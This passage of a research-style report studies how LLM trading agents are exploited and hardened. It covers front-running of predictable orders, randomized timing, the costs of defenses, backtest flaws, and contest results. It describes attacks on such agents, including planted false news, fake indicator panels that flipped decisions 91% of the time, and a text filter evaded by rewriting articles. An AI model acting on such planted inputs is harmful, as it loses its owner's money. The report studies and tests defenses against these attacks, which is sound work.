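An investor without special information may do better by announcing an order in advance, a practice known as sunshine trading. Market makers charge more when they fear that a buyer knows something they don't. Admati and Pfleiderer showed in 1991 that an announcement can reduce this fear and attract others to take the opposite side. But it also risks letting others buy before the investor does.

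Hyperliquid provides unusually good data on this. Its built-in TWAP order splits a trade into pieces sent every 30 seconds and shows everyone the direction, total size and duration from the start. Using data from July 2025 to March 2026, Barone and Lillo compared 465,000 of these announced orders with split orders they reconstructed from traders who used their own software.

Announced orders moved the price about 8.9 basis points less between start and finish than hidden orders of the same size, duration, share of trading and volatility. The price change that remained after the orders ended was about 5 basis points smaller. The advantage was greatest for orders that finished quickly, and it largely disappeared when at least 3% of a day's volume traded during the order.

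If announcing an order caused this whole difference, the example agent could more than double its profit margin of 4 basis points by announcing its orders. But different kinds of traders chose the two methods. Addresses that used only one method placed 86.6% of the orders, and the address predicted the method almost perfectly. Traders tended to buy with hidden orders after the price had fallen and with announced orders after it had risen. Adjusting for these price moves reduced the difference only from 8.9 basis points to 8.7, but no such adjustment can account for what the traders knew.

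The smaller lasting price change suggests that announced orders contained less information, as they would if well-informed traders avoided announcing. Other traders' response also looks too small to explain the 8.9 basis point difference. While an announced order was running, about $4,200 more was on offer near the current price, but this lowered the cost of an immediate $10,000 trade by only 0.025 basis points, and the spread between the best bid and ask widened slightly. Selection therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, though the data cannot show how much.

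Hidden orders cost more to execute when they ran in the same direction as orders others had already announced. The lasting price change was about 0.9 basis points larger for each additional 10 percentage points of announced orders in the surrounding split-order flow. This fits the theory, because once some buyers have shown that they are probably uninformed, traders have more reason to suspect that the rest are informed.

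Stock-market evidence on the effects of being noticed is mixed. Sağlam found no savings for uninformed investors whose orders were merely predictable, perhaps because followers who have to infer an order from its pieces may remain unsure why someone is trading. Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) found that large orders cost 7.6 basis points less when natural counterparties, investors who want the opposite trade for their own reasons, traded one standard deviation more. An investor who hides an order too well may miss these counterparties.

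The example agent has a clear reason not to announce its orders. Its edge of 15 basis points comes from expecting a price change that others have not yet acted on, and announcing a purchase would invite them to act first. Open announcements suit trades that are not based on a forecast, such as a large fund's scheduled rebalancing.

### Predictable traders on Base

The clearest cases of traders' habits being exploited come from Base, where outsiders normally can't see pending trades. Heimbach and colleagues found three wallets there that followed a fixed loop in early 2025. About every two minutes, one of them spent a similar amount of ETH on a different token, more than 230 times. A bot bought the token in a block shortly before each purchase and sold it in a block shortly after.

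In one cycle the bot spent 0.000688 ETH, the wallet spent 0.0758 ETH, and the bot then sold its tokens for 0.000726 ETH. The bot gained less than 10 cents at an ETH price of $2,000, but that was more than 5% of what it had spent. It reinvested everything, and its stake grew by 19% over three cycles. Its purchases were less than 1% of the wallet's, so they hardly changed the price the wallet paid, but a bot with more money could have taken much more.

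Attackers that guess when a trade is coming profit less often than those that can see it. This bot made money on 51% of its 239 attacks and earned $206 in total before fees. Another bot, active on Base while a software fault was exposing pending trades, profited from 99% of its attacks. Two more bots, probably run by one operator, made 1,448 attacks in the spring of 2026 on wallets whose trades followed less rigid patterns, and earned $941 before fees. They may not have relied on prediction alone, because they also matched unusual fees that their victims had set.

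A private relay doesn't prevent an attack based on prediction, because the attacker doesn't need to see the pending order. A tight slippage tolerance still limits what each attack can take. The remaining defense is to make the trades less predictable. If the wallets had waited a random time between one and twenty minutes before each new purchase, the bot would have had to hold obscure tokens for much longer, with no guarantee of a buyer. Choosing the next token unpredictably would have been even better, because the bot would not have known what to buy.

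### What to randomize

**Timing.** A small agent can gain the most from varying when it trades, provided its edge lasts for hours. In the first example, an agent that bought 50 shares at ten o'clock every morning lost $1.20 a day to a trader who bought first. If the agent picks a random moment in the morning, that trader has to hold the shares for up to a few hours, while other sellers post new offers at the old price. *Are you trading predictably* (Heston, Korajczyk and colleagues, 2011) gives another reason to vary the hour. Stocks that did relatively well in one half-hour tended to do well in the same half-hour on later days, which suggests that a buyer with a fixed routine may repeatedly buy when the price is high.

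Adding a few random seconds to a daily schedule achieves little, because a follower can buy a minute earlier. A better method is a Poisson schedule, in which the chance of a trade in the next minute is always the same, however long ago the last one was. An observer who knows the average rate still can't tell when the next trade will come. Some waits are very long, however, so the method suits rebalancing much better than trading on news. *The CoinAlg Bind* (2026) includes an algorithm with a Poisson schedule, averaging two trades a day, in its tests of how leaked information affects profit.

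Skipping trades at random is usually too expensive. In the ten o'clock example, the other trader gains $1.20 when the agent trades and loses $1.20 when it doesn't, because the trader then has to sell 30 shares at the bid of $99.98. The agent would therefore have to skip at least half of its trades to make the scheme unprofitable. That would cost the agent an average of $1.75 a day, which is more than it was losing to the scheme.

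Spreading an order over several brokers or exchanges lets each one see only part of it. Xu and Cheng cite evidence that institutions use multiple brokers for this reason. A small investor has less choice, because the broker usually decides where to send the order. On a blockchain, the owner can use several wallets, but observers can link them if one wallet visibly funds the others. On Hyperliquid, an owner who uses separate accounts also loses volume discounts on fees.

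**Size.** Irregular pieces help most with large orders that take hours to fill. Varying their sizes by 10% to 20% adds only 1% to 4% to the impact cost, so even small savings can cover it. For blockchain trades, the smallest size the attacker thinks possible matters most. According to *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (2026), an attacker who knows only a range of sizes can be sure of a profit if the bottom of that range is large enough. In the earlier pool with $2,000,000 on each side and a 0.3% fee, attacking an order below about $6,000 loses money. Varying orders between $8,000 and $16,000 therefore gives no protection in that pool, but if the minimum is lowered to $4,000, the attacker risks a loss.

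Varying its order size by 10% would cost the example agent less than a cent per trade in a large stock, but the agent would gain almost nothing from it. Noise protects the part of an order that has not traded yet, and the agent's $5,000 order fills all at once. The order would also be hard to detect without added noise. In the model stock above, where ordinary trading varies by 10,000 shares, even a follower whose estimate is off by only 1,000 shares can't tell whether someone bought 50.

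This changes if many agents make the same trade. If 1,000 owners run the same model on the same news at the same time, their $5,000 orders add up to $5 million. Outsiders may be able to predict an agent's next trade by running a copy, since Wang and Saxena's test agent always repeated its decision when the news was unaltered. Changing the size of each order would not hide that they all go in the same direction. Separate random delays would spread the orders out, as long as software outside the language model chooses the delays, since a copy of the model might choose the same one.

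## Testing the hardened agent and counting what it still earns

Several defenses that each cost little can cost a lot when combined, so an owner needs to test the complete agent before giving it money to trade. The test also has to show whether the agent has an edge at all, because defenses can slow an unprofitable strategy's losses but can't make it profitable.

### Comparing the agent with and without a defense

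The basic test needs four runs on the same market data: with and without the defense, each with and without an attack. Yan and colleagues used part of this design. They gave every agent the same starting money and prices, switched on one attack at a time, and compared attacked runs with clean ones. Adding a defended agent to both kinds of run shows what the defense costs as well as what it saves. An invented result for the example agent might look like this:

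| Average daily profit | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defense | $20 | −$130 |
| With the defense | $18 | $3 |

The defense costs $2 on a quiet day and cuts the damage from an attack from $150 to $15, so it is worth having if attacks come on more than about 1.5% of days (2 ÷ 135). The tester should also log every order that the defense blocks, shrinks or delays, and work out what the order would have earned. The tester should compare news checkers at the same false-positive rate.

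In Wang and Saxena's benchmark, a fake panel of technical indicators changed the agent's decision 91% of the time when it was about to hold, but only 12% of the time when it was about to buy. Tests therefore need to include cases where the agent is about to make different decisions. The text filter that Lu and Zhang tested looked perfect until they rewrote the planted articles to evade it, so a tester should also tell the attacker which defense is in place and allow a fixed number of attempts to get around it.

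Testers should check the log to confirm that the defense was running. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two large groups of agents that traded crypto for their users. In one 48-hour period, a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without the protective orders they should have had.

Total profit varies too much by chance to show what a cheap defense costs. Barton and colleagues found that groups of agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart. Of two otherwise identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. Suppose a defense changes the example agent's profit by $5 a day, and the daily difference between the defended and undefended versions varies randomly with a standard deviation of $100. It would take about 1,600 trading days, more than six years, for the $5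 to reach twice its standard error.

The noise is much smaller if the agent makes the same decisions with and without the defense. Limits, relays, auctions and random delays act after the model has decided, so a tester can record the model's orders once and replay them with each defense. Wang's benchmark stores every reply for replay, and it reproduced every recorded trade in 91 runs. News checks change what the model reads, so testing them requires new runs, each repeated several times.

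### Why backtests flatter agents

A backtest replays past prices and calculates what the agent would have earned, but the model may have read about the test period in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Luna named the direction correctly 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. Its recall was much weaker for dates after its training ended. But showing Luna the real company names did not improve its forecasts, so it is unclear how much memory inflates its trading results. Testing on prices from after the training cutoff avoids this problem.

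The test software can also reveal future data to the agent by mistake. To check for this, Wang replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If anything the agent saw before that day changed, information had leaked. When the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions, the check caught all 48 leaks Wang had planted. With fixed dates, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs, because the agent made decisions only every fifth day.

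Many backtests also assume that every order fills completely at the closing price. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) points out that this favors some strategies over others because they trade at different rates. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test, warns that leaving out costs may overstate returns, especially for agents that rebalance often. The agent in *AgenticAITA* (2026) made 139 trades in five days and lost $15.07. Its positions totaled $26,079, so another 10 basis points of cost per completed trade would have added $26 to the loss.

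Past prices also can't respond to the agent. In an ordinary backtest, nobody trades ahead of the agent's orders or plants a story for it to read, so the test leaves out every loss to exploiters. A simulated market with other traders can include these losses, but the results then depend on how the tester makes those traders behave. The survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) finds that results get worse when testing moves from past data to live markets.

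### Results in manipulated crypto markets

Yuan and colleagues went beyond an ordinary backtest by altering past crypto prices. They ran 12 models on four versions of the data. The first was clean, and the second had random price noise of 2% and occasional bursts of volume. The third added false breakouts, in which the price seems to leave its usual range but then returns. The fourth, the adversarial version, planted false signals in popular technical indicators. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and combined the return, the return relative to risk, the share of winning trades and the largest fall.

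The seven models with nearly constant scores all got between 32 and 34, probably because they hardly traded or just bought and held. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 traded actively and scored about 47, and their scores differed by less than 2.5 points between versions. Google's Gemma3-27B scored 62.7 on clean prices but 34.2 on noisy ones. Even its noisy score was no worse than those of the seven models, and its weighted average of 51.7 was the highest.

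The clean score matters as well as the drop under manipulation, because the inactive agents had no profit to lose and would rank among the best on the drop alone. These results come from only six crypto tasks. The scores don't measure exploitability, because the altered prices did not adapt to the agent and nobody profited from its mistakes.

### What language-model traders have earned

Contests with real money have mostly ended in losses. In October 2025 the US company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek $10,489 after just over two weeks, while the other four had lost between 42% and 59%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the largest loss, by OpenAI's model, at 63%.

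In Nof1's next contest, eight models traded US technology stocks under four sets of rules. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that they lost about a third of the money overall and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. The model with the best result made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. ThinkAdvisor also cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only two. Nof1's planned second season had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

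A few weeks of trading with borrowed money reveal little about an agent's skill. Longer tests that compare agents with buying and holding are more informative. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran agents on live prices for two months in a system called Agent Market Arena. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) replayed four months of prices for 20 large US stocks. The next table compares their results with Wang's from 2026. For Agent Market Arena, it shows a single agent that used GPT-4.1.

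| Test | Length | Trading costs included | Agents' return | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Market Arena, Tesla | 2 months | No | +40.8% | +46.9% |
| Agent Market Arena, BioMarin | 2 months | No | +3.8% | −6.9% |
| Agent Market Arena, Bitcoin | 2 months | No | −3.3% | +0.7% |
| StockBench, 13 models | 82 trading days | No | −2.8% to +2.5% | +0.4% |
| Wang, averages of 6 models | 217 trading days | Yes | −0.6% to +8.1% | +12.1% |

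Eight of the 13 StockBench models beat buying and holding, but by at most 2.1 percentage points before trading costs. The results also depended on the choice of stocks. Kimi K2 gained 1.9% with 20 stocks but lost 0.5% with 30.

Wang's tests are the most informative about whether there is an edge to protect, because they separate stock picking from overall market movements. Over three market periods, none of the 91 runs had a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained. This excess return averaged −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Across 9,101 purchases and sales, the average decision earned 10 basis points less than an index fund over the next five days. The interval ran from −30 to +9, so even its upper end is below the 15 basis points assumed for the example agent.

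In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested another design, in which models ranked 100 US stocks every day in 2024, and found little profit. After trading costs of 10 basis points, 13 of the 18 portfolios in their main comparison lost money on average, and the best earned 2.16% a year. Longer reasoning brought no reliable gain. In *LiveOption* (2026), typical returns were negative in every option-trading task. In a live currency test in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, results ranged from a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss, and models that traded more often did not reliably earn more.

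The most recent large record of agents run by ordinary users shows a similar result. Barton and colleagues followed more than 500 agents from June to August 2026, most of them trading pretend money at live prices. In the last week, 15% of the active agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. By late July the agents had lost $217,000 after fees. Fees alone don't explain the loss, because the agents would still have lost $148,000 without them.

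*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the main counterexample. Its practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. But the account ran on the system's fixed fallback rules instead of live language-model decisions, and its largest fall from a peak was bigger than the fund's. The gain is therefore weak evidence that a language model adds an edge.

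Stronger models might do better, since most of these tests used small or older ones. Barton and colleagues checked this by giving three leading models 416 recorded trading situations, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Models have improved since that test in June. For now, the edge of 15 basis points is an optimistic assumption, and an owner should show that their agent has it before relying on the calculations that follow.

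### What it costs to run the agent

*Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, estimates a year's model costs by multiplying trading days, decisions per day and cost per decision. The cost per decision varies widely between models. In the test by Barton and colleagues, the 416 decisions cost $8.25 with Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents each.

| Decisions per day | qwen3.7-plus | Claude Fable 5 |
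|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.20 | $4.89 |
| 26 (every 15 minutes of a stock-market day) | $0.52 | $12.73 |
| 96 (every 15 minutes, day and night) | $1.90 | $46.99 |

Simpler tasks cost less. Chen and Wang paid an average of half a cent each time GPT-5.6 Luna scored 25 stocks, so ranking 100 stocks once a day would cost about 2 cents. Model prices change quickly, and *Agentic Trading* advises testers to report the date of the prices they used. Even if the model were free, the data would still cost money. All the services for which Robinhood lists a price came to about $5 per trading day.

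Blockchain network fees depend little on trade size, so they take a larger share of the trades that small accounts make. A 50-cent fee is one basis point of a $5,000 trade but ten basis points of a $500 trade. The example agent's 8 basis points of ordinary trading costs include this fee.

Chen and Wang convert the model bill into basis points by dividing it by the account balance. By the same method, the example agent's total running costs of $15 a day are 3 basis points of its $50,000 account, or about 7.6% over a year.

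### The completed profit account

Suppose the example agent trades tokens on Ethereum, so that all six defenses apply. It nets $20 a day before losses to attacks and the cost of defenses. Three of its ten daily trades depend on news and lose half their edge every hour. The other seven lose half their edge over 6.5 hours.

Without defenses, the agent has a one-in-2,500 chance each day of losing its whole $50,000, which costs $20 a day on average. It loses $150 to a false story every 30 days, or $5 a day. Sandwich attacks cost it $9 a day, the average found earlier for public trades, and people who predict its regular orders take another $1.

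The defenses work as follows:

- Hard limits stop 90% of the expected theft. They also block an honest trade every three or four days, which costs $1 a day.
- Source checks catch 90% of false stories, block 5% of genuine ones and take five minutes. The blocked trades and the delay cost about $1.80 a day.
- Ignoring news until someone confirms it takes an hour. By then the edge is 7.5 basis points, less than the trading costs, so the agent drops its three news trades and gives up $10.50.
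- A private relay cuts sandwich losses to 10 cents and causes enough missed trades to cost $1.
- A batch auction charges 2 basis points, and one order in ten expires. With the delay, this costs $12.70.
- Random delays of up to ten minutes on the seven slower trades cost 50 cents and remove most of the loss from prediction.

These figures are assumptions, except for the sandwich losses and the auction fee, which are measurements. The table shows the expected daily losses that remain with each defense. Net profit is $20 minus those losses and the cost of the defense.

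| Setup | Theft | False news | Sandwich attacks | Prediction | Cost of defense | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defenses | $20.00 | $5.00 | $9.00 | $1.00 | $0 | −$15.00 |
| Hard limits | $2.00 | $5.00 | $9.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Source checks | $20.00 | $0.50 | $9.00 | $1.00 | $1.80 | −$12.30 |
| Ignoring unconfirmed news | $20.00 | $0 | $6.30 | $1.00 | $10.50 | −$17.80 |
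| Private relay | $20.00 | $5.00 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.00 | −$7.10 |
| Batch auction | $20.00 | $5.00 | $0 | $1.00 | $12.70 | −$18.70 |
| Random timing | $20.00 | $5.00 | $9.00 | $0.20 | $0.50 | −$14.70 |
| Limits, source checks, relay and random timing | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $4.30 | $12.90 |
| All six | $2.00 | $0 | $0 | $0.20 | $20.80 | −$3.00 |

Hard limits help the most and are the only defense that, when used alone, makes the agent profitable. With four defenses, the agent makes a profit of $12.90 a day. Adding the other two makes it lose money, because it gives up its news trades and pays auction fees to prevent losses that cheaper defenses have already mostly removed.

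Some limits may improve an agent's results even when nobody attacks it. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved their agents' results by 39 basis points per position, though the agents would still not have been profitable. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding the forced sale of positions bought with borrowed money, so it should be smaller for an agent that doesn't borrow.

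### Where defenses overlap and where delays add up

A private relay cuts sandwich losses to 10 cents a day, which leaves almost none for a batch auction to prevent. The auction would have to improve prices by about 2.6 basis points to be the better choice, and the agent could then stop using the relay for those trades.

Source checks overlap in the same way with a rule to ignore unconfirmed news. With checks in place, false stories cost this agent only 50 cents a day, so dropping all news trades makes no sense. The owner can have it ignore only the stories that fail the check.

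Hard limits also overlap in the losses they prevent. Moving $40,000 out of the agent's reach saves $16 a day at the original risk of theft, but only $1.60 if an address list and other limits already stop 90% of thefts.

Delays have the opposite effect, because each one takes more of the same edge. For example, if a news trade has an edge of 15 basis points that halves every ten minutes, a five-minute source check costs 4.4 basis points. Waiting another 30 seconds in a batch auction raises the loss to 4.8, and the auction fee brings it to 6.8. Before these defenses, the trade made only 7 basis points after ordinary costs, so together they remove almost all of its profit even if nobody attacks.

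An owner therefore has to test the chosen combination as well as each defense alone. A practical method is to start with hard limits, then keep adding whichever defense raises expected profit most until no remaining defense raises it.

### How large the account has to be

Running costs stay about the same as an account grows, while trading profit grows with it. The smallest account that breaks even is:

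break-even size = daily running costs ÷ (daily turnover per dollar of capital × net edge)

Net edge is what remains of each dollar traded after trading costs, losses to exploiters and the cost of defenses. With four defenses, the example agent earns $27.90 a day before running costs on $50,000 of trades, a net edge of 5.58 basis points. Because it trades its whole capital once a day, it needs about $26,900 in capital to cover running costs of $15 a day. The undefended agent has a net edge of zero, so it could not cover those costs with any amount of capital.

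A cheaper model greatly reduces the break-even size. With $5 of data and ten decisions by qwen3.7-plus, it falls to about $9,300. With the same data and Claude Fable 5 deciding every 15 minutes around the clock, it rises to about $93,000.

The formula applies the same percentage cost to trades of every size, but market impact makes larger trades cost more in percentage terms. Suppose market impact accounts for 3 of the agent's 8 basis points of trading costs and rises in proportion to trade size. With $15 of running costs, the agent then makes money only with an account between about $20,000 and $123,000, and earns the most at about $72,000. A larger account would have to spread its trades over more assets or deeper pools.

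### When the answer changes

The next table shows the agent's daily profit for different edges and attack frequencies. The first amount in each cell is the profit without defenses, and the second is the profit with the four defenses. For simplicity, we assume the defenses always cost $4.30.

| Edge | One tenth of the assumed attacks | Assumed attacks | Three times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | −$8.50 / −$9.60 | −$40.00 / −$12.10 | −$110.00 / −$17.70 |
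| 12 basis points | $1.50 / $0.40 | −$30.00 / −$2.10 | −$100.00 / −$7.70 |
| 15 basis points | $16.50 / $15.40 | −$15.00 / $12.90 | −$85.00 / $7.30 |
| 20 basis points | $41.50 / $40.40 | $10.00 / $37.90 | −$60.00 / $32.30 |

The four defenses are worth their cost once attacks reach about 13% of the assumed frequency, whatever the agent's edge. The edge does determine whether the agent should trade at all. At the assumed attack frequency, the agent needs an edge of at least 12.4 basis points with the defenses and 18 without them.

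The test results fit better with the agent having no edge. In that case, it would lose almost $60 a day even with its defenses, or close to 30% of the account in a year, and the owner would do better to stop trading than to add another defense.

Even a positive result may not be good enough. A profit of $12.90 a day is about 6.5% of the account per year. If the assumed edge includes the general rise of the market, the owner has to compare this with an index fund, which returned 12.1% in Wang's 2026 period and needs none of these defenses.

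### Slow and fast strategies

Portfolio rebalancing loses the least from hardening. Suppose an agent trades $1,000 a week to restore fixed weights. An auction fee of 2 basis points costs it 20 cents a week, and a random delay of several hours costs almost nothing. The agent doesn't need news, so nobody can mislead it with a false story. Each trade can wait for the owner's approval, which removes most of the risk of theft. One decision a week also costs little. But rebalancing may have no edge, and a fund can do it for a small fee.

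Fast news trading loses the most because every check delays its trades. It also faces the most false information and needs the most model calls and data. If its edge halves every minute, a five-minute check leaves about 3% of it.

Barton and colleagues found some evidence for slower trading. Positions their agents held for at least a day returned 0.23%, while those held for less than an hour lost 0.15%. The agents chose when to close each position, so the difference doesn't prove that holding longer would have helped the losing ones. But it suggests that an owner should test a slower version of a strategy before paying to protect a fast one.

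### What an agent without an owner would lack

Some of these defenses need only software, while others depend on a person or a company:

| Defense | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Limits enforced by a broker, stock auctions | A brokerage account in the name of a person or company |
| Adjustable limits on a crypto wallet | Someone other than the agent to control changes |
| Approval of large transfers | A second signer |
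| Delayed transfers | Someone who can cancel them |
| Source checks | Access to original documents and independent reports |
| Private relay, crypto batch auction, random timing | A wallet and software |

Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed Robinhood in letting outside agents trade. These agents trade for customers, so an agent without an owner could not open an account of this kind in its own name. It could still use a relay, randomize its orders and check public sources.

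The agent could also put its money in a wallet whose limits nobody can change. An attacker then couldn't persuade the agent to raise the limits, but the agent could never add a new exchange or correct a mistake in its address list. If a loss limit halted trading, nobody could investigate before trading resumed. A time delay on transfers would be useless without someone to cancel the fraudulent ones.

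Another program could act as the second signer, which would help if it checked different information or applied fixed rules. But a copy of the same model reading the same feed could accept the same false information. In the profit account above, an agent with the other three defenses but no hard limits would lose $4.10 a day instead of earning $12.90.
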